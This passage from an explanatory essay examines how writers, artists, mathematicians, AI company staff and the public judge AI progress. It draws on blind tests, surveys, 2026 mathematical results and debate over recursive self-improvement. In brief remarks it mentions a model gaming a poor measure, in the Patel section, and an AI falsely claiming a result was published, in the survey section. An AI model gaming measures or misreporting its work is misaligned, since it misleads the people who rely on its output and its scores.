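An odds ratio of 1 means no preference. Because the formula squares the odds, an odds ratio of 4 means AI won only two comparisons out of three. The percentages below are AI's win rates, calculated with this formula.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
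| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The trained writers clearly rejected the passages AI wrote from prompting alone, while general readers thought them slightly better written than the human passages. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its passages.

Although the trained writers were the harsher judges, they saw the bigger improvement. AI's share of wins for quality rose by 31 points among them and by only 13 among general readers. Someone with a low opinion of AI's writing may therefore be well placed to notice when it gets better. (The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30.)

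The test covers a narrow kind of writing. A 450-word piece has hardly any plot to get wrong, and the human writers were imitating someone else's style. The test doesn't show whether AI could write a good novel.

### What trained readers notice

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) also analysed the explanations that the 28 writers and an earlier group of 131 lay judges had to give for their choices. The lay judges mostly wrote about flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and the characters' inner lives. The two groups could therefore notice the same thing and disagree about whether it was good. For example, a sentence that spells out what a character feels makes a passage easier to follow, but a trained writer may want to cut it.

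The trained writers often agreed with one another, so their judgements weren't just personal taste. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. They may still share a taste they learned on similar courses.

The trained writers disliked the prompted passages partly because they sounded like AI. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly it flagged a prompted passage, the less the trained writers liked it, while general readers hardly minded. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés explained about 16% of this link before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards.

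If experts see faults that others miss, they may rate AI lower in their own field than elsewhere. A novelist is an expert judge of prose but a lay judge of pictures, and might conclude that AI is poor at fiction and superb at illustration. An illustrator might conclude the opposite. Under the task-mix claim, the novelist would instead extend a low opinion of AI's fiction to its pictures. These blind tests can't show which happens, because each covered only one kind of work.

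### Blind tests of pictures

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked 11,000 readers to sort 50 pictures into human art and AI art. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the human works were mostly prestigious, from Renaissance paintings to digital art. Most of the AI pictures came from AI art hobbyists. Alexander rejected any AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and mostly avoided the familiar style of the image generator DALL-E.

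The median score was 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Professional artists averaged 66%, and professional artists who hated AI art averaged 68%.

An artist friend of Alexander's explained what was wrong with *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a ruined gateway that he especially liked. Its ornaments didn't look like anything, and one column had a doorway for no reason while the other had arches that trailed off. She said human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be.

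Most people had also spotted that the picture was AI, even though the fault sounds like one that only an artist would see. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the responses and found that only 9% of people thought a human had made *Ancient Gate*, compared with 22% among those who had picked it as their favourite. The artist's advantage may have been more in explaining the fault than in sensing it.

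Other research from the same period found a clearer advantage for artists. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) compared how well 180 crowdworkers, more than 4,000 professional artists and 13 expert artists experienced at identifying AI images could tell human art from AI art. The crowdworkers generally couldn't, the professionals did much better, and the experts did better still. But the professionals had volunteered through artists' groups on social media, so they may have been unusually interested in spotting AI.

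Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) found no such pattern in a newer test, *Judging AI-generated paintings*. They surveyed 356 people in March 2025, showing each person six pairs of pictures and asking which picture in each pair was AI-generated. One was a real painting, such as Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker*, and the other was a version made with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers generated 120 candidates and chose six that kept the original's subject, composition and style and had no conspicuous errors.

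| Art education | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 46.6% |
| Some | 221 | 58.4% |
| Professional | 57 | 52.6% |

Only the middle group did reliably better than guessing. The professionals' true average probably lies between 46% and 59%, below the 66% that artists scored in Alexander's test. The lower score could mean image generators had improved, but these pictures were also close copies of real paintings, and six pairs are too few for a general conclusion.

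Results varied widely between pairs. For *The Merry Drinker*, 86% of people correctly identified the AI version, but for Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, 67% mistook the real painting for the AI one. Huang and colleagues suggest that Wood's smooth surfaces and stiff figures may match what people expect AI art to look like. If so, a rule of thumb about AI's typical faults misled them.

Both Alexander and Huang's team removed the obvious failures before showing the pictures, so they tested human-selected examples of AI's best work. An artist who searches online for reference images also sees plenty of worse ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who say they hate AI art may be fed up with seeing so many bad examples. They could be right about what they see every day and still do badly on a test of selected pictures.

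### When lay judges stop noticing improvement

Once people can no longer tell AI work from human work, they may stop noticing improvements in AI work. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report that more than 12,500 players of an online game were right in 62% of about 287,000 judgements. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on deliberately difficult images. They scored 54% and improved little when they tried again.

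Even a perfect image generator could lower a score of 54% by only four points, to the 50% that people would get by guessing. Someone who judges AI by whether they can spot its work would see rapid progress until their score fell to 54%, and hardly any afterwards. An expert who still scores 66% could go on noticing improvements for longer, because their score can drop by another 16 points.

However, people can still prefer one piece of AI work to another when they can't tell either from human work. General readers slightly preferred the prompted passages to the human ones, and they preferred the fine-tuned passages to the human ones by a wider margin.

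Lay readers' preferences may be a poor measure of quality, though. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson and five by ChatGPT 3.5. On a seven-point scale, readers gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human ones 4.18. They identified the source correctly 47% of the time. If they gave a newer model's poems a 6, it would be hard to tell whether the poems were better or just easier to enjoy.

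People also tend to credit humans with AI work they like. In Alexander's test, respondents said a human had made their favourite picture 77% of the time, while other people said so about the same pictures only 55% of the time. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a human had made it. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people liked a picture because they thought a human had made it, or the reverse.

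Either way, this could hide progress. Suppose someone sees 100 AI pictures, 20 good and 80 bad, and recognises 80% of the bad ones as AI but only 20% of the good ones. They recognise 64 bad pictures and 4 good ones, so about 6% of AI art seems good to them. A year later, half of the 100 pictures are good. Now they recognise 40 bad ones and 10 good ones, so 20% seems good. The true share of good pictures has risen by 30 percentage points, but the share among those they recognise as AI has risen by only 14. These numbers are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever good AI work is sufficiently harder to recognise than bad.

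### What people hear about the work

Outside blind tests, people often know that AI made a work, or have read about the model. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024 in which 27,491 people rated poems and stories. The researchers told some readers that AI was involved and others that a person had written the same text. Mentioning AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

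In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes how the researchers tried to remove this penalty by giving the AI a name and a gender, having participants read about AI's abilities first, and presenting the story as a collaboration with a person. None of these changes reliably reduced it. People seemed to mark the writing down mainly because it felt less authentic.

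Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for an AI label among 254 readers of very short stories. But stories labelled as AI-written were rated 4.52 out of 7 on average, about 4% lower than the 4.72 for those labelled as human-written. That drop is close to what Raj's team found, and the sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. The label affected how long readers thought a story had taken to write much more, with typical estimates of 6 minutes for AI and 148 for a human.

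The penalty for an AI label may not affect what people do. In an experiment with 654 people, Abel, of Bowdoin College, found that participants rated a story lower when it had an AI label, but spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

Descriptions of a model affect people's opinions too. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

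Before starting the tasks, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those whose model had been undersold rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. How the model was described had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work, which depended on the model's actual capability.

The quality of the work also had little effect on people's opinions. Its correlation with the change in opinion was −0.01 on a measure of usefulness and ease of use, and 0.11 on a measure of intelligence. Whether the model had met people's expectations correlated more strongly with that change, at 0.47 and 0.50. The correlations for quality may be too low, because GPT-5 scored the work and agreed only weakly with human raters, and noisy scores can hide a real link. But the scores were accurate enough to show that better models produced better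 work.

This could distort people's views of progress in creative work, where they have no test results to check their impressions against. A writer who expected little from a new model might think AI had improved greatly, while another who had read an announcement full of praise for the model might think progress had stalled.

### Why writers are sceptical

Writers' scepticism could come from slow progress in AI prose, their own higher standards, how companies set up their models, or dislike of AI. Blind tests can check some of these explanations better than others.

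There is good evidence that trained writers apply a higher standard than general readers. When both groups judged the same prompted passages, trained writers chose AI for quality 27% of the time, compared with 57% for general readers.

Writers' judgements also depend heavily on how the model is set up. They rejected passages from prompted models, including GPT-4o, but preferred GPT-4o's passages to human ones after fine-tuning. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". A writer who tries the ordinary chatbot may describe that voice accurately and still underestimate what the underlying model can do. Better instructions may not reveal that ability, because the prompted models already had 20 sample passages to work from. Fine-tuning did reveal it and was cheap, at a median of $81 per author including generating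 the text, but few writers will see the results.

Dislike of AI is harder to rule out. The judges saw no labels, but the trained writers may well have recognised the prompted passages as AI writing and marked them down for it. Fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the recognisable manner, so the reversal doesn't show which of them had mattered. One way to find out would be to tell writers that a person wrote the prompted passages and see whether they still reject them.

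None of these tests shows whether AI is improving slowly at prose. Progress may be slow, since a computer can't check a story the way it checks code, but Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only one generation of models, now obsolete. To measure the rate, the same judges would have to compare models from several years blind, using the same instructions.

Some people may remain sceptical however much AI writing improves. Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers that they had preferred AI passages, then interviewed them. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise. Some also came to see the purpose of writing less in the quality of the text than in the process and intention behind it. Someone with that view can accept that AI writes better every year without thinking it is getting closer to doing what a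 writer does.

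## What mathematicians' experience says about other fields

AI's mathematics is easier to judge than its fiction, because a computer can check a proof line by line. Mathematicians may argue about whether an AI's theorem matters or who deserves credit for it, but they can usually settle whether the proof is right. In 2026, AI became so much better at proving theorems that many mathematicians changed their view of AI within months. Some people took this as a sign of what would happen in other fields.

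### Three results from autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down was a famous open problem. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a proof that a smooth outside force can make such a flow break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. Later that month, Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense* that mathematicians were still struggling to follow the argument.

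In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a simple estimate. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Members of the Lean community ran the code independently and it passed. But it is about 17 million lines long, and people haven't yet worked out why the proof works.

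Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI proved, within hours of each other, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, explains it using square tables of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant quickly even for large tables. The new proofs show that they cannot do the same for the permanent, because the work needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

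People still played a large part in such results. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. But some of November's smaller results came from a 16-year-old running AI on a laptop. When a computer can check a proof, mathematicians don't have to rely on the author's reputation to trust it.

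### What mathematicians had expected

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the change to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected that so soon. Some who had dismissed AI as too error-prone began trying it. But olympiad problems have known answers, so it was unclear whether AI could do research.

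In February 2026, Fields medallist Martin Hairer still thought mathematics was fairly safe because he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea. In March, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, told an OpenAI audience that using AI in mathematicians' existing ways of working was still "a little bit awkward". He expected more from new ways of working designed around AI. In October, according to DeepTech, Tao estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050, but Alpöge announced the proof a month after that estimate.

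Hairer and Tao may well have been right about what AI could do in February and March. But Tao's October estimate was about the rate of progress, and the event he was forecasting came roughly 24 years sooner than he estimated. So someone who accurately judges what AI can do now in their own field may still be poor at predicting what it will do there next. This is only one forecast, though, and the event was unusually hard to predict.

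Some of the surprise may also have come from unequal access to models. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that another of Alpöge's results that autumn came from an internal version of Claude that the public can't use. A mathematician with an ordinary subscription could have judged the model available to them accurately and still not have expected such results.

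People can also avoid changing their minds about AI by setting a different test for it. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI solved Millennium Prize problems such as Navier–Stokes. He complains that some people now say they never doubted AI could do this, and name something else it would have to do before it was time to panic.

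### What young mathematicians reported

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. They asked whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". Of the 266 who answered, 69.9% said it had gone down.

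The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, just after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems on 6 October, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A survey now might well find more pessimism.

The 69.9% doesn't show how much people's chances had fallen, because someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who went from 50% to 5%. It also doesn't show how many will leave, or why. The question didn't mention AI, although the one before it did, and some respondents were worried about university funding. The researchers, who describe the survey as an informal temperature check, spread it through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

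The figure also doesn't directly measure how capable respondents thought AI was. One respondent wrote that AI had sped up their progress and let them work on several problems at once, but that they were "much more pessimistic about the future" because it might soon overtake them. Matt Baker, an established mathematician, has similarly mixed views. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), he calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his career stage, and he has used it to prove new theorems, but he worries about what it could destroy.

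Respondents' experiences with AI differed widely. One whose research involves a lot of programming said AI had made writing code dozens or hundreds of times more efficient. Another found that it invented code commands and often slowed them down. A third asked it to prove a small lemma for use in a larger theorem. The AI correctly answered that the lemma was true, but it gave a faulty proof and claimed that the result was already published without being able to give a source. The respondent called the attempt a complete waste of time and money.

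These differences could come from the tasks, the models or the way people used them. About 17% of respondents were paying $200 a month for ChatGPT's top subscription, according to DeepTech, so many others were probably using something weaker. Brandenberger and colleagues asked which tasks people used AI for, which models they used and what they thought of AI in mathematics overall. Comparing those answers person by person would help test the task-mix claim, but the article mostly reports each question separately.

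A few respondents generalised beyond mathematics. One called AI "a tide sweeping over all human activity" and thought it parochial to worry about mathematics in particular. Another, in applied mathematics, was comfortable betting that AI wouldn't replace the ability to apply ideas across disciplines. The survey didn't ask everyone about other fields, so it can't show which view is more common.

### Patel's argument from mathematics to everything else

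The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out a much more detailed case for generalising. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away earlier in the year, and now expects it by 2030. Together with a follow-up discussion, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, and quickly. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
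2. They do it through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, without having to invent new theories.
3. Much AI research is similar. Companies want to know whether a change makes a model better, which they can measure, and don't much mind if nobody can explain why.
4. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
5. Automated researchers will then fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.
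6. Better learning methods help with almost every kind of work, so AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects progress in mathematics to carry over to AI research first, and then to everything else, so he isn't assuming that AI's leap in mathematics means one in video editing is about to follow.

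That follow-up opens with a reader asking whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. The reader did, and was "not seeing" anything like what Patel described. The reader may be right about their own job, but that experience is only weak evidence against Patel's prediction, which depends on what AI can do in a few research laboratories.

The second and third steps face more serious objections. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either, and that AI research depends less on new theory than mathematics does. This is a fair answer if the next advances in AI come from trying many variations on known methods, but a weaker one if they require a new idea.

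Cindy Wu, another critic, argues that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. A model can learn to score well on a poor measure without becoming more useful. Patel suggests measures that would be harder to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. But being able to measure a result doesn't make the research easy. In November, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff on any task drawn from the organization's work.

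Patel's opinion changed a lot in a year. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he was "moderately bearish in the short term" and puzzled over why people who expected human-like AI soon were also enthusiastic about training it on verifiable outcomes. He now says AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. He may be responding sensibly to strong evidence, or he may be giving too much weight to the most spectacular example.

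### Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mainly disputes the fifth step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he gives a 10–20% chance that in the next three years AI will keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

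The answer depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI software takes a year to become twice as efficient. Ten such doublings would make it about a thousand times as efficient. If each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, because better AI does better research, all ten take a little over three years. If each takes 20% longer, because the easy ideas have already been found and experiments still need scarce chips, they take 26 years.

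These numbers are invented, but they show why two people can agree about AI's ability in mathematics and still differ by a decade in their forecasts for everything else. A new way of training AI usually has to be tested in an expensive experiment, while a proof does not. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how much a shortage of chips would slow AI research.

Patel also cites direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, including METR's findings at Anthropic. Some of the other evidence, such as a figure from OpenAI, is less informative because it measures how much researchers use AI but not how much they get from it. The top tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of AI agents a day to over $7,000 worth in one summer.

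Erdil still expects plenty of progress. He thinks that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### What carries over from a leap in mathematics

A leap in one field is evidence about another only if they share some of the causes. Suppose AI's gain in a typical field is *m* points and its gain in mathematics is *g*. If gains vary about equally in both fields, and the correlation between them is ρ, a reasonable estimate for the other field is

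*m* + ρ(*g* − *m*)

If *m* is 10 and *g* is 40, the estimate is 34 when ρ is 0.8 and 16 when ρ is 0.2. Expecting the same 40-point gain everywhere assumes that ρ is 1, while treating mathematics as no evidence about other work assumes that it is 0.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI, but some causes of the progress in mathematics clearly apply elsewhere. Companies use the same general models for many kinds of work, so more computing power can improve the models' performance in all of them. Training methods developed for one field can also help in others. Patel points out that researchers first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming, and that they are now useful in many other areas.

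He also describes a study he funded, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in law or medicine. But the study looked only at pre-training, and companies' heavy spending on specialised data suggests that expertise in particular fields does matter.

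GPT-6 Astra improved much more at mathematics and professional work than at design, which suggests that the correlation is neither 0 nor 1.

Machine checking of proofs is the cause least likely to carry over to other fields. If an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each try and makes 10,000 independent attempts, about ten will be right, but someone still has to find one of them.

| How someone chooses an answer | Chance that it is right |
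|---|---|
| A checker that never makes mistakes | 99.995% |
| A judge who accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones | About 2% |
| At random | 0.1% |

If a model gives 10,000 answers and only ten are right, a judge who rejects 95% of the wrong ones would still accept about 500 of them along with the ten right ones. More attempts wouldn't help, because the number of wrong answers accepted would grow as fast as the number of right ones. In mathematics, companies can turn extra computing power into correct proofs even when the model is usually wrong, but a law firm that asked for 10,000 draft contracts would mostly end up with more drafts to read.

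Many fields lie between these extremes. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but each trial takes years and nobody can run 10,000 of them. AI might rapidly get better at suggesting drugs while patients see very little change.

### Uneven progress within mathematics

Even within mathematics, being able to check an answer doesn't guarantee that AI will find it. Number theorists have long searched for unusual *elliptic curves*, which come from equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. They want to know which points on a curve have coordinates that are whole numbers or fractions. On this curve, (3, 5) is one such point, because 25 = 27 − 2. A line that just touches the curve there meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another. Repeating such steps produces infinitely many more.

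Some curves need several starting points, because no single one leads to all the others. A curve's *rank* is the number of independent starting points that each lead to infinitely many other points. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit. Bischoff recounts that mathematicians took more than 18 years to get from a curve of rank at least 28 to one of rank at least 29. Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days.

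By 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) had posted on a social network for mathematicians that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. Elkies had found the rank-28 curve in 2006. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* lists the new curve's 32 starting points, so anyone with suitable software can check them.

Quanta Magazine headlined its November account "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they did not settle whether ranks have a limit. But the record rose three steps in a few months, which is extremely fast compared with the previous 18 years. A slower rise from here might not reflect a limit of AI either, because a curve of rank 33 may not exist.

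Other parts of mathematics are hard to check. A proof is right or wrong, but a new definition or theory is good if it turns out to be useful, and mathematicians may need decades to find out. In Patel's June interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, they discussed how this can take a century. An AI company can't wait that long for a training signal. So a mathematician who mostly proves lemmas may already find AI better than a human colleague, while one who mostly looks for new concepts may find it much less useful.

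## What AI company staff and the public expect of AI

People who work at AI companies use AI heavily, often for technical work. If people generalise from their own tasks, these staff should think more highly of AI than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to a large sample of American adults. The two groups gave very different answers about what AI would be able to do by 2030, but similar answers about what it could already do.

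### The expectations-gap survey

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compare answers from 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 American adults. They asked about eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. For each task, people said when they expected AI to be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether companies would use it. Other questions covered people's own jobs, the time AI saves and unemployment.

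| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The first row covers adults with and without jobs, the two about people's own work cover only workers, and the last covers only workers who use AI at work.

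The researchers also used an economic model to estimate the growth implied by each person's answers. The median for 2030 was 5.4% a year for the public, which would double the economy in about 13 years, and 17.1% for staff, which would double it in a little over four. These figures come from the model, not from people's own growth forecasts, but even the public's median would be a boom by the standards of recent decades.

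The two samples differ in ways that make them harder to compare. 박정환 (2026) writes in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the report, that the adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it misses anyone who doesn't use the internet. The polling company Morning Consult weighted the adults' answers to match the population by age, sex, education, income and other traits, but Anthropic didn't weight the staff answers. All departments took part, but if engineers were more willing to answer than recruiters or lawyers, the averages would lean towards engineers' views.

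Adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The analysis leaves those answers out. Staff didn't have that option, although they could skip a question. This difference can't explain the gap over Nobel-level discoveries. Even if 21% of adults had answered "don't know" to that question and all of them expected such a discovery by 2030, the share of adults expecting one would be 0.79 × 39 + 21, or about 52%, still far below the 91% among staff.

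### Similar views of today's AI

According to 박정환, AI company staff and the public judged AI's current abilities similarly. This is some evidence against the task-mix claim, because if Anthropic's programmers assumed AI was as good at everything as it is at code, they should have rated it higher than the public did on other tasks too.

AI company staff and the public may have agreed partly because the questions named specific tasks. People asked "How good is AI?" may think of their own work, but they have to think about emails if the question is "Can AI write an everyday email as well as a professional?" The choice of tasks could also have produced some of the agreement. If nearly everyone thinks that AI can write emails, and few think that it can already make Nobel-level discoveries, the groups can't differ much on those two questions.

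The groups could agree for different reasons. A retired teacher might rate AI highly after reading about it in the news, and an Anthropic engineer might do so after watching it work all day. They might also mean different things by "as well as a skilled professional", as the trained writers and general readers did when they judged prose.

Still, the result suggests that people's work may influence how fast they expect AI to improve more than how good they think it is now. Two people can easily agree about the level and disagree about the future. Suppose that in August 2026 both think AI can finish a typical eight-hour task half the time. One has seen the time horizon in their field double every four months, and the other every 20 months, roughly the difference METR found between programming and Tesla's self-driving software. If each expects their own trend to continue until the end of 2030,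 they will predict:

| | Doublings in 52 months | Time horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 13 | About 65,500 hours |
| Doubles every 20 months | 2.6 | About 48 hours |

The first figure is more than 30 years of full-time work, and the second is just over a week. Both people may judge today's AI correctly. The skew comes entirely from each person's assumption that AI in general is improving at the rate they see in their own field.

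Staff have seen their own work change quickly. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic engineers and researchers said that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. A year later, 59% of staff said that a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI. The questions and the people differed, so the surveys don't measure a trend exactly, but they are consistent with a workplace where AI seems to improve very fast.

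These reports may also exaggerate the time saved. The developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Such errors matter here because Sacher and colleagues found that beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in implied growth.

### Predictions about one's own job

The two groups were answering about different jobs, so the gap between 28% and 75% need not mean that they disagree about AI. An Anthropic engineer works almost entirely on a computer, unlike a care worker or an electrician.

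Let *c* be the share of someone's work that can be done on a computer, and *q* the share of that computer work that AI will be able to do by 2030. AI could then do *cq* of the whole job. Suppose everyone agrees that *q* will be 80%, but *c* averages 94% among AI company staff and 35% among American workers. Their predictions for their own jobs will then average 75% and 28%, as in the survey. These values of *c* are invented, and real workers surely disagree about *q* too, so the example shows only that a large gap in predictions about people's own jobs can arise without any difference of opinion about AI.

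The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't have this problem because everyone was predicting the same thing, so the answers are better evidence of a real disagreement. But such a discovery is far from most people's work, at Anthropic or anywhere else, so respondents had to extrapolate or rely on what they had heard.

News may well influence such answers. Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, shortly after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the biggest change on any question. The survey doesn't show what caused the rise, but coverage of AI in mathematics is a more likely explanation than a change in people's own tasks, because few people's jobs can have changed enough in a month to account for it.

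### The link with unemployment

Within both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. In Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, a summary of this and another Anthropic report, the lines relating the two answers have nearly the same slope. In simplified form, each line is

expected unemployment = *a* + *b* × share of own work AI can do

Suppose that *b* is 0.05 in both groups, so that an extra ten points of one's own work goes with an extra half a point of unemployment. The 47-point difference between the groups' averages would then lead staff to expect unemployment about 2.4 points higher, even though both groups connected the two things in the same way. (The value of *b* is made up for the example.)

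Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public probably differ in their experience of what AI can do, rather than in their theories of the labour market. This fits the task-mix claim, particularly its third step, because people seem to be reasoning from their own jobs to the whole economy.

But the correlation could arise without any such reasoning, because people's general expectations of AI, from very rapid progress to a passing fad, will raise or lower their answers to both questions. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could show randomly chosen workers how well AI does part of their own job, then see whether this changes their predictions for unemployment.

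### What the public thinks AI does well

For its first Public Record, Anthropic (2026) commissioned a larger YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted between 1 November and 11 December 2025. People rated how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks "today". For research, 75% thought AI was at least as good as a human, compared with 44% for service and support, the lowest of the 14 tasks.

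These figures include people who answered "don't know" in the total, unlike the figures in the expectations-gap survey, so the shares among people with an opinion must be higher. At least on these tasks, the public doesn't seem to underrate AI much, and may overrate it. The 31-point range also shows that people think AI is better at some tasks than others.

It is less clear whether they have the order right. In the GDPval comparisons of autumn 2025, AI did better on the tasks of counter and rental clerks than on those of almost any other occupation, although serving customers sounds like the service work that the public rated lowest. Both the GDPval result and the public's rating could be accurate, because GDPval tested documents, while most people probably judge customer service by conversations with a chatbot that couldn't solve their problem.

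People were more willing to have AI involved in tasks they thought it did well. As in Gans's model, they could therefore miss improvements in the tasks they never give it. Even for research and data analysis, where people thought most highly of AI, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

Fear of losing jobs to AI is lower among people who use it daily but higher among people whose occupations are more exposed to it. In the Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), however, Claude users in more exposed occupations worried more about being displaced, as did those who reported the largest speedups. Heavy users may already be more enthusiastic about AI, while people in exposed jobs have more to lose. A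 survey that combined frequency of use and kind of work into a single measure of "exposure" would obscure these opposite patterns.

### Comparing occupations

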